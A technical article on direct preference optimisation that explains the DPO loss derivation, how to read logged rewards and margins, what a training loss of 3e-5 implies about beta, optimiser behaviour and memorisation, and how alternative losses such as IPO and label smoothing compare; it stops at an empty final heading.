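# Interpreting very low DPO training loss: overfitting, reward margins and the behaviour of the trained model

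## What does DPO train, and what do its logged numbers mean?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example holds a prompt and two answers, one labelled as better, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss function that an ordinary training loop can minimise.

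That loss is the number people watch during a run. It starts at 0.693, and in some runs it falls to around 3e-5, more than 20,000 times lower. The loss is calculated from the probabilities of particular texts, so it doesn't directly measure how good the finished model is. Interpreting a low value requires knowing how the formula uses those probabilities.

Developers still use DPO in current models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's training report on its open model family, describes three stages for the reasoning models: supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers), DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning. In Apertus 1.5 8B, another open model, DPO comes after a reinforcement-learning stage, according to the checkpoint list in *Represented but misread*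 (2026).

### Pairs, answers and the reference model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for the DPO code in the company's TRL training library, gives a minimal example with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen answer "blue." and the rejected answer "green."

Real pairs are longer, and the label need not record a person's preference. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes Olmo 3's DPO data. In 125,000 pairs, the chosen answer comes from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, so the label relies on the rule of thumb that the larger model writes better. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more contain multi-turn conversations.

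A language model produces an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

$\pi$ is the model and $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Log-probabilities that use natural logarithms are measured in nats, and an increase of 1 nat multiplies the probability by about 2.72. A 200-token answer in which each token has probability 0.5 has a log-probability of about −139 nats.

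Small changes in the log-probability of each token add up to a large change for the whole answer. If each of those 200 tokens goes from a probability of 0.50 to 0.53, the answer's log-probability rises by almost 12 nats, making the answer over 100,000 times more probable. DPO works with these whole-answer sums, so large numbers in its logs can come from small changes at each token.

The trainer compares the probabilities of the policy, which is the model being trained, with those of a frozen reference model. The reference is usually the checkpoint from which the policy started, and Hugging Face's trainer uses that checkpoint by default. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the supervised fine-tuned model that generated the answers. If that model isn't available, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers, so that the reference is closer to the text in the pairs.

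### Deriving the loss

To get from labels to a loss, DPO needs an assumption about how labels come about. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, in which every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that answer 1 wins depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

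If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. No finite difference makes the preference certain. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

The other starting point is the objective of RLHF. For each prompt it asks for the policy that maximises

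$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of answers sampled from the policy. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is the constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers and is zero when the two models agree. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because the policy could otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

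Writing out the KL term and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model with each answer reweighted according to its reward. These weights do not sum to one. Dividing them by their total, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, gives a proper distribution:

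$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is at its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. If one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference policy's odds of the first over the second by about 7.4 when $\beta=0.1$, but by only 1.2 when $\beta=1$.

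This solution is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. The trick in DPO is to run the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a label that contains two language models and no reward model. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the labels gives the DPO loss:

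$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. The reward margin, $m$, is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer. The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$.

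An implicit reward differs from the reward in the derivation by the cancelled term, $\beta\log Z(x)$. This term varies from prompt to prompt, so a chosen reward of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another do not show which answer is better. A negative implicit reward means that the policy now gives the answer less probability than the reference does, not that the answer is bad.

The derivation shows that minimizing the DPO loss gives the RLHF optimum when labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the comparisons cover the possible answers. A real run has a finite set of pairs, often with one label each, and the derivation guarantees nothing about the policy trained on them.

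### What beta does to the numbers

Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and 0.1 is also the default in TRL. Other runs use very different values. For example, *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting a model's training data, trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with $\beta=5$.

Under the standard loss, a reward margin of 5 requires the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers to grow by 50 nats at $\beta=0.1$, but by only 1 nat at $\beta=5$. A logged margin or loss is therefore hard to interpret without knowing $\beta$. One variant that Hugging Face offers averages the log-probabilities over tokens before multiplying by $\beta$, so its values are not comparable with those of the standard loss.

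### The gradient and its weight

The gradient shows which pairs drive the training:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-m)\;\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

A step against this gradient pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets how hard each pair pushes. It is the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that the rejected answer would have won, and Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on RLHF, labels it "how wrong". At a margin of −2 it is 0.88, at zero it is 0.5, and at a margin of 5 it is below 0.007. Pairs in the wrong order therefore dominate the update, while pairs with a wide positive margin contribute almost nothing. (Anyone checking the algebra should use the gradient in the main text of Rafailov and colleagues; the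 version in their appendix has the two answers swapped inside $\sigma$.)

In their 2023 experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the chosen log-probability and lowering the rejected one without the weight. When summarising Reddit posts, the resulting model repeated the word "when". They attribute this to unconstrained minimisation of the rejected answers' likelihood, which the weight prevents by shrinking as the margin grows. The logistic loss, which produces this weight, is still the default in TRL.

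### Why the loss starts at 0.693

Before the first update, the policy and the reference are usually the same model. Every log-ratio is then zero, so every margin is zero, and the loss on each pair is $-\log\sigma(0)=\ln 2\approx 0.693$. This holds for any $\beta$, any data and any answer length.

The loss measures change relative to the reference, so a model that already gives "blue." a far higher probability than "green." still starts at 0.693. A separate quantity, ranking accuracy, measures whether the policy itself gives the chosen answer the higher probability.

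The loss before any update is a useful check on the set-up. If it is well away from 0.693, the policy and the reference are not behaving as the same model, perhaps because someone loaded a different checkpoint as the reference. Dropout, which randomly silences parts of a network during training, would also make two identical copies give different probabilities. Hugging Face's trainer turns it off in both models by default. The trainer also reports an average over ten steps by default, so the first printed value can already be slightly below 0.693.

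All this applies to the logistic loss. TRL accepts fifteen settings for the loss type and can combine several in one run, and loss values from different settings are not directly comparable. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) notes that a common alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), has a loss on a different numeric scale, and advises judging an IPO run by its accuracy and margins.

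### What the trainer logs

The main entries in a TRL log, following Hugging Face's definitions, are these:

| Name in the log | What it measures | Value when policy and reference are equal |
|---|---|---|
| loss | average DPO loss over the logging interval | 0.693 |
| rewards/chosen | average implicit reward of the chosen answers | 0 |
| rewards/rejected | average implicit reward of the rejected answers | 0 |
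| rewards/margins | average reward margin, with $\beta$ included | 0 |
| rewards/accuracies | reward accuracy: the share of pairs with a positive reward margin | 0, since a tie does not count |
| logps/chosen, logps/rejected | average log-probability that the policy gives to the tokens of the chosen or rejected answers | depends on the text |

Reward accuracy doesn't depend on the size of a positive margin, so a margin of 0.001 counts as much as a margin of 50. Like the margin, it is measured relative to the reference model. An accuracy of 100% means that in every pair, the policy has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference. The rejected answer can still be the more probable of the two.

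The log also contains the size of the gradient, the entropy of the policy's next-token predictions, and the share of tokens in the chosen answers that matched its top prediction.

The logged rewards are log-probability differences between the trained model and the reference model, multiplied by $\beta$. In a thread on Hugging Face's forum, *DPO*, a user reports a chosen reward that rises to 15 and a rejected reward that falls to −35, and asks what the numbers are, since they cannot be probabilities. The margin between them is 50. If the run used the default $\beta$ of 0.1, the log-probability of the chosen answers had risen 150 nats above the reference model's, and that of the rejected answers had fallen 350 nats below it. For a 300-token answer, a gain of 150 nats averages half a nat per token, which multiplies each token's probability by about 1.6 on average.

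The trainer computes all of these numbers by running the policy and the reference over answers already in the dataset, without sampling new answers from the policy. The evaluation metrics are the same quantities computed on a second set of pairs. For Olmo 3, Qwen models wrote both answers in 125,000 of the pairs, so the rewards on those pairs measure how much more or less probable Qwen's answers have become under Olmo. They don't measure what Olmo itself writes in reply to the same prompts. Lambert therefore tells readers who try a small DPO run to look at sampled answers alongside the margin, in case the margin widens while the model's own text deteriorates. Measuring the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's sampled answers to another model's, takes a separate test.

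## What does a training loss of 3e-5 imply?

On a single pair the loss is $\ell=\log(1+e^{-m})$, so each value of the loss corresponds to exactly one reward margin $m$. Solving for the margin gives

$$m=-\log\left(e^{\ell}-1\right)\approx-\log\ell\quad\text{when }\ell\text{ is small}$$

At $\ell=3\times10^{-5}$, the margin $m$ is 10.4. The modelled probability that the chosen answer wins is $\sigma(m)=e^{-\ell}$, or 0.99997, so the rejected answer would win about one comparison in 33,000. This figure is calculated from the probabilities of two language models, and real judges may prefer the rejected answer far more often.

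The margin changes slowly with the loss because it depends on the loss's logarithm. A loss ten times higher, 3e-4, implies a margin of 8.1, and a loss ten times lower, 3e-6, implies a margin of 12.7.

### The same loss at different values of beta

Dividing the margin by $\beta$ gives the log-ratio gap, which is how far, in nats, the policy has moved the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the rejected answer's. The last column of this table assumes that both answers are 200 tokens long and that half of the gap comes from a rise in the chosen answer's log-probability and half from a fall in the rejected answer's.

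| $\beta$ | Log-ratio gap at a loss of 3e-5 | Factor by which the odds of chosen over rejected have grown | Average factor per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 nats | 8 | 1.005 |
| 0.5 | 21 nats | about $10^{9}$ | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 104 nats | about $10^{45}$ | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 1,041 nats | about $10^{452}$ | 13.5 |

At $\beta=0.5$, a run can reach a loss of 3e-5 by changing each token's probability by about 5%. At $\beta=0.01$, splitting the change evenly between the two answers may not be possible. A chosen answer that starts at −139 nats, as in the earlier 200-token example, can gain at most 139 nats, because no log-probability can exceed zero. The other 900 or so nats of the required margin have to come from making the rejected answer less probable.

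With $\beta=5$, a loss of 3e-5 corresponds to a gap of 2.1 nats, which may not be enough to reverse the reference model's ranking of the two answers. If the reference model favoured the rejected answer by 3 nats, the trained policy still favours it by 0.9 nats.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that runs with nearly the same loss can end at very different distances from the reference model. The loss depends on $\beta$ and the gap only through their product, so Kruzhilov paired runs with different values of $\beta$ but the same product of $\beta$ and learning rate, using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In one comparison, 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models trained with $\beta=0.01$ and $\beta=0.02$ had validation losses of 0.5210 and 0.5219 after six epochs, but their KL divergences from the reference were 0.81 and 0.28 per token.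 On another dataset, runs with $\beta=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$ ended with losses of 0.583 and 0.585 and a tenfold difference in KL divergence. These losses are far above 3e-5, and the runs trained only small adapter matrices (LoRA) added to the model. The loss depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the gap however low it gets, but the size of the difference in KL divergence has to be measured.

A smaller $\beta$ does not always move the policy further. In Kruzhilov's sweep at a fixed learning rate, the KL divergence per token rose from 0.04 at $\beta=0.0005$ to 1.0 at $\beta=0.0025$, then fell to 0.01 at $\beta=0.3$. The gradient carries a factor of $\beta$, so at the smallest values it was too weak to move the policy far. The table gives the movement that a run must have made if it reached a loss of 3e-5, and many runs with a small $\beta$ will never reach that loss.

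Gaps above 104 nats occur in practice. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) trained seven models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with $\beta=0.1$ and report final gaps from 204 nats for Mistral 7B to 1,540 for Qwen3-8B. They measured the gap as the policy's log-probability difference, without subtracting the reference model's, so the comparison with 104 is approximate. The gap also varied widely between random seeds, with four runs reaching 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 nats after 1,000 steps.

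### From one pair to an average

A logged loss is an average over many pairs, and many different sets of margins have the same average loss. The formula still limits what those margins can be. The loss is a convex function of the margin, so the average loss is at least as high as the loss at the average margin $\bar m$:

$$\log\left(1+e^{-\bar m}\right)\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-m_i}\right)=3\times10^{-5}$$

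The average margin is therefore at least 10.4, and it equals 10.4 only if every pair has the same margin. It has no upper limit. For example, if 99% of pairs have a margin of 50 and the remaining 1% have a margin of 5.8, the average loss is again 3e-5, nearly all of it from the 1%, but the average margin is 49.6.

A pair with a negative margin has a loss above 0.693. If the average loss over $N$ pairs is 3e-5, the total is $N\times3\times10^{-5}$, which is below 0.693 when $N$ is less than about 23,100. In a set that small, every pair must have a positive margin, so reward accuracy is 100%. Larger sets can contain a few exceptions. At this loss, at most 11 of Olmo 3's 260,000 preference pairs could have a negative margin.

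The same argument works for other thresholds. A pair with a margin below 5 has a loss of at least 0.0067, so fewer than 0.5% of pairs can have a margin that low. At least half of the pairs must have a loss of 6e-5 or less, so the median margin is at least 9.7.

These bounds apply only to the pairs in the average. With the default settings in Hugging Face's trainer, a run on one GPU processes eight pairs per step and logs every ten steps, so each printed loss covers 80 pairs. Those 80 losses add up to at most 0.0024, so even a pair that accounted for the whole sum would have a margin of 6.0. The thousands of pairs outside those ten steps could have any margin. The model also changes between steps, so the 80 losses don't describe a single set of weights. Applying the bounds to the whole training set requires computing the loss on every pair with the final weights.

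### The gradient vanishes, but the weights may keep moving

The weight $\sigma(-m)$ on each pair's gradient starts at 0.5. It equals $1-e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the pair's loss. For small losses this is almost equal to $\ell$, so a pair with a loss of 3e-5 has a weight of about 3e-5, roughly 1/16,700 of its starting value.

For an isolated pair and gradient descent in infinitely small steps, Xu and colleagues solve for the margin as a function of training time $t$:

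$$e^{m}+m=\beta^2t+C$$

The starting margin sets the constant $C$. Once $e^m$ is large, the loss is about $1/(\beta^2t)$, so each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as long. The margin never stops growing, but its growth becomes very slow. Starting from zero, it takes about 220 times as long to reach 10.4 as to reach 5.

With plain SGD, this slowdown would probably end training in practice before the loss reached 3e-5. Kruzhilov treats a pair as finished when $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ drops below a tolerance that stands in for gradient noise, the decaying learning rate and the limited number of steps. His SGD sweep suggests a tolerance of about 6e-4. At $\beta=0.1$ and a loss of 3e-5, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ is only 3e-6.

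Most DPO runs, however, use Adam or its close variant AdamW, which is the default in TRL. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average $\hat g$ of the gradient and a running average $\hat v$ of its square. With learning rate $\eta$, its step is

$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat g}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

If all gradients become 1,000 times smaller and stay that way, $\hat g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ both shrink 1,000-fold and Adam's step hardly changes. Kruzhilov uses this algebra to explain why Adam largely cancels the factor $\beta$ in the gradient. It also applies to $\sigma(-m)$ if that factor falls slowly and at a similar rate for all the pairs that matter.

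Adam's constant $\epsilon$, normally $10^{-8}$, eventually breaks the cancellation. Kruzhilov estimates that it halves the step once the overall gradient norm has fallen to about $\epsilon\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of trainable parameters. His Qwen3-4B run had 33 million trainable parameters, so the threshold is 5.7e-5. Rescaled to $\beta=0.1$, that run's first logged gradient norm would be about 9. If nothing else about the gradient changed, the 16,700-fold reduction at a loss of 3e-5 would bring the norm to 5e-4, which is still nine times the threshold, and Adam would take steps at around 90% of their full size.

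The size of Adam's updates also depends on how quickly the loss fell. By default, $\hat v$ keeps 99.9% of its value at each step, so if the gradients suddenly shrink by a factor of 16,700, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ takes about 19,000 steps to shrink by the same factor. Until then, it is too large relative to the new gradients, and the updates are small. If the loss declines gradually over a long run, the updates stay closer to full size. The learning-rate schedule can still stop them, since TRL's default lowers the rate to zero by the last step.

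A pair's margin can change even when its own gradient is negligible, because all pairs share the model's parameters. In Xu and colleagues' equation for many pairs, an update from one pair shifts the margin of every other pair whose gradient overlaps with it, up or down depending on the sign of the overlap. This may explain their largest gaps. If the reference model's own gap was small, a gap of 1,540 nats at $\beta=0.1$ means a reward margin of about 154, and the pair's own weight is then around $10^{-67}$, too small for a 32-bit number. The pair's own gradient therefore can't have caused the last part of that growth, which probably came from other pairs or from the momentum in Adam's running average.

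The loss can therefore look flat at zero on a linear plot while the policy continues to move away from the reference. Plotting the loss on a logarithmic axis, or plotting the margin, makes this movement visible.

### Checks for a false reading

All of these conversions assume that the logged number is the standard DPO loss, computed on the right tokens against the right reference model. The logged reward margin offers a quick check, because an average loss of 3e-5 requires an average margin of at least 10.4 over the same pairs. If the log shows an average margin of 4 instead, at least one of the two numbers is wrong or on a different scale.

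**What the average covers.** TRL's printed loss covers only the latest logging interval, but some reports give an average over the whole run, which can almost never be as low as 3e-5. The first step's loss is 0.693 and later losses can't be negative, so $T$ equally weighted steps average at least $0.693/T$. Even if the loss dropped to zero right after the first step, a run would need more than 23,100 steps to average 3e-5. Over 2,000 steps, the lowest possible average is 3.5e-4.

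If the reference model is the wrong checkpoint, the reward margin includes differences that training did not produce. The simplest check is to run the starting model through the same code before any update, which should give a loss of 0.693. Hugging Face's TRL trainer has an option to evaluate at the start. If someone restarts training by loading a half-trained checkpoint as the model and names no reference, the trainer uses that checkpoint as the reference too. The loss jumps back to 0.693, and the margins from then on leave out everything learned before the restart. TRL can also update the reference during training. When a user turns this feature on, TRL by default replaces the reference every 512 steps with a mixture of 60% current policy and 40% old reference. A loss of 3e-5 then describes the gap to a recent mixture, and the distance from the original model may be much larger.

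By default, TRL truncates the combined prompt and answer to the first 1,024 tokens. With a 1,000-token prompt, only the first 24 tokens of each answer remain, so a low loss reflects only those tokens. If truncation removes both answers entirely, the margin is zero and the loss stays at 0.693.

Masking errors can lower the loss artificially. If the code counts padding tokens after the shorter answer, the model can widen the margin by learning to predict padding. It can exploit an end-of-answer token in a similar way if only one of the two answers has one. Decoding the tokens that enter the sum for a few pairs will expose both errors. Counting the prompt tokens is harmless, since they contribute the same amount to both answers and cancel.

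**Scaling.** Training code often splits a batch into parts and divides each part's loss by the number of parts. If a custom loop uses 16 parts and logs one of these divided values, a true loss of 4.8e-4 appears as 3e-5. The margin is then 7.6, not the 10.4 implied by a loss of 3e-5, and the first value in the log would be 0.043 instead of 0.693. TRL's loss weights, which multiply the terms when a run combines several losses, can also rescale the total.

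**Numerical precision.** TRL trains in bfloat16 mixed precision by default. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits, and between 128 and 256 it can represent only whole numbers. If custom code stores whole-answer log-probabilities of that size in bfloat16, each one can be off by up to half a nat, and the four in a log-ratio gap can be off by up to 2 nats together. This changes the margin by up to 0.2 at $\beta=0.1$ and by up to 10, almost the whole margin, at $\beta=5$. Summing in 32-bit precision avoids the problem. Computing $\sigma(m)$ in bfloat16 and then taking its logarithm causes a separate error. The format has no value between 0.996 and 1, so it rounds 0.99997 to 1 and the loss becomes exactly zero. A built-in log-sigmoid function avoids this.

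The meaning of a training loss of 3e-5 depends on the loss type. A hinge loss, $\max(0,1-m)$, is zero for every pair with a margin of 1 or more, so at $\beta=0.1$ a value of 3e-5 is compatible with gaps of about 10 nats, compared with 104 for the standard sigmoid loss. IPO has a finite target for the gap, so a low IPO loss means that the gap is close to that target. Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled DPO loss that starts at zero and becomes negative as the model learns, so a value of 3e-5 on that scale means that the policy has barely moved.

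Most of these variants can be told apart from standard DPO by the first logged loss, since the hinge loss starts at 1 and Kruzhilov's at 0. The exception is TRL's length-normalised loss, which averages log-probabilities over tokens and starts at 0.693, as standard DPO does. With that loss and $\beta=0.1$, reaching 3e-5 would require a gap of 104 nats between the per-token averages for the chosen and rejected responses, which is so extreme that a bug or a different $\beta$ is more likely.

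## Has the model memorised the pairs, or were they easy to tell apart?

A run can reach a training loss of 3e-5 in two ways. The model may have memorised the labels of individual pairs, which doesn't help with new pairs. Or it may have learned a feature that separates chosen from rejected answers across the whole dataset, such as their length or the style of the model that wrote them. The training loss is equally low in both cases. The best starting point for telling them apart is how often people would disagree about the labels.

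### The lowest loss that noisy labels allow

Suppose a randomly picked labeller prefers answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and the model has a reward margin of $m$ in favour of A. The expected loss over labellers is

$$L(m)=-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is lowest at $m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where it equals the binary entropy of $p$:

$$H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

No model can do better than this on labels from new people, however large it is.

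| Share of labellers who prefer the more popular answer | Lowest expected loss | Reward margin at that loss | Log-ratio gap at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.41 | 4 nats |
| 75% | 0.562 | 1.10 | 11 nats |
| 90% | 0.325 | 2.20 | 22 nats |
| 99% | 0.056 | 4.60 | 46 nats |
| 99.9998% | 0.00003 | 13.1 | 131 nats |

The last row allows about one label in 470,000 to go against the model. That is much stricter than the one in 33,000 that a margin of 10.4 implies as a modelled probability, because each label that goes against the model has a loss of 10.4 at that margin. If one label in 33,000 did so, the expected loss would be 3.4e-4, over ten times too high.

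The table's first column is $p$, not the rate at which two labellers agree with each other. If two labellers agree on 75% of pairs, and $p$ is the same for every pair, then $p$ is about 0.85 and the floor is 0.416. The floor also depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If labellers are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the other half, the average $p$ is 0.75 but the floor is 0.347.

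Training loss can go below the floor because most datasets record only one label per pair, so the average leaves out labels that disagree with the recorded one. In a set of 20,000 human-labelled pairs with $p=0.9$, about 2,000 have a label that most people would reverse. With so few pairs, an average loss of 3e-5 requires a positive margin on every pair, including those 2,000. A general rule about which answers people like would get them wrong, so the model must have fitted them individually. If new labellers judged the same pairs, 18% of their labels would differ from the originals. With margins of 10.4, the expected loss on the new labels would be about 1.9, much worse than the 0.693 of an untrained model.

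On ordinary human labels, a training loss of 3e-5 shows that the model has memorised the pairs. Some apparent noise may be predictable, for example if one person labelled many pairs and the prompts reveal who it was, but hardly enough to leave only one unexpected label in 470,000.

Labels from AI judges can be noisy too. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two answers have equal scores in about 17% of pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with AI-assigned scores. If those ties are labelled at random, they alone put the loss floor for the whole dataset at 0.118. If a fixed rule breaks the ties, that floor may not apply, because a model might learn the rule.

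Some synthetic pairs have no label noise. In 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, for example, the chosen answer always comes from the larger Qwen model. A policy that recognised the smaller model's writing could reach a very low loss on these pairs without memorising any of them.

### Why beta does not stop the margin from growing

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, explain why DPO has no built-in protection against fitting single labels. They first circulated the argument in October 2023. It starts from a family of objectives, one for each non-decreasing function $\Psi$:

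$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $p^*(y\succ y')$ is the true probability that a labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\mu$ is the policy that generated the comparison answers. Choosing $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO when labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. This function has no upper limit, and raising a preference probability from 99% to 99.9% increases it by about as much as raising the probability from 50% to 91%.

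Now suppose every labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$. Bradley-Terry can represent this only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi^*(y)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))/\beta}$$

and with an infinite reward difference the right-hand side is zero for every $\beta$. The KL penalty no longer limits how far the policy moves on this pair.

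Real preferences are rarely unanimous, but a pair with one label records them as if they were. If 80% of people prefer $y$, the best margin is $\log 4$, or 1.39, which is a gap of 14 nats at $\beta=0.1$. Even three labels would all agree 52% of the time. When the labels are unanimous, the DPO loss has no minimum at any finite margin, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, whatever $\beta$ is.

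Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less, despite using the same labels, because reward models tend to underfit in practice. Regularisation keeps their scores finite, and the KL penalty can counteract a finite reward. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection. The paper mentions early stopping as a partial substitute.

The argument treats the probability of every answer as freely adjustable, but in a language model all pairs share the same parameters and training ends after a finite number of steps. The supporting experiments are also simple bandit problems (choices among a fixed set of actions, with no text involved). Even if the best margin is infinite, the model can still generalise well. If the larger model's answer is always the chosen one, widening the margin on every pair makes the model overconfident at worst, and it will still rank new pairs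 from the same source correctly. The argument therefore explains how DPO can memorise labels at any $\beta$, but not whether a particular run did.

### Losses with a finite best margin

Azar and colleagues' own remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses $\Psi(q)=q$. Since $q$ can't exceed 1, near-certain preferences no longer produce unlimited rewards. Write $h$ for the log-ratio gap between two answers. IPO compares $h$ with a target of $1/\beta$ if the first answer won and 0 if it lost. Averaging the two orders in which one can list the same pair gives

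$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(h-\tfrac1\beta\big)^2+(-h)^2\Big]=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\text{constant}$$

The squared term on the right is the training loss, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives it in the same form. At $\beta=0.1$ the target is a gap of 5 nats, which multiplies the odds of chosen over rejected by 148. The loss starts at 25, and a pair with a loss of 3e-5 has a gap within 0.0055 nats of the target.

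Some versions of the formula use a different scale. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) puts the constant inside the square, as $(\beta h-\frac12)^2$. The target is still 5 nats, but the loss starts at 0.25, and a loss of 3e-5 corresponds to an error of 0.055 nats.

IPO limits how far a memorised pair can move the policy, but it doesn't prevent memorisation. If 75% of labellers favour an answer, the expected IPO loss at $\beta=0.1$ reaches its minimum of 18.75 at a gap of 2.5 nats. A training loss of 3e-5 therefore means that the model has matched individual labels under IPO too, including the ones most people would reverse.

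*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out a further weakness of IPO, which is that it controls the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not the policy's distance from the reference. Both answers could lose 100 nats while the gap stayed at 5. Hu and colleagues prove a related result for a broad family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. Under mild assumptions, if minimising such a loss improves the policy on prompts where the reference was poor, it must also move the policy away from the optimum on prompts where the reference was already optimal.

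Label smoothing is a smaller change to DPO. It treats each label as wrong with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$:

$$\ell_\varepsilon(m)=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is the expected loss from earlier in this section, with $1-\varepsilon$ in place of $p$. At 10% smoothing, it reaches its minimum of 0.325 at a margin of 2.2 and rises at wider margins. A logged loss of 3e-5 in a run that was supposed to use 10% smoothing therefore means that the setting had no effect. Smoothing has the same limitation as IPO, because the model can still push every mislabelled pair to a margin of 2.2 in the wrong direction.

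*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent proposal to train several policies on separate subsets of the pairs and combine them to favour answers on which the policies agree. Only one policy is trained on any given pair, so the others should give little support to a label that it memorised. The paper's guarantees cover the tabular case, in which the policy is a table of free probabilities.

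### What reward models memorise

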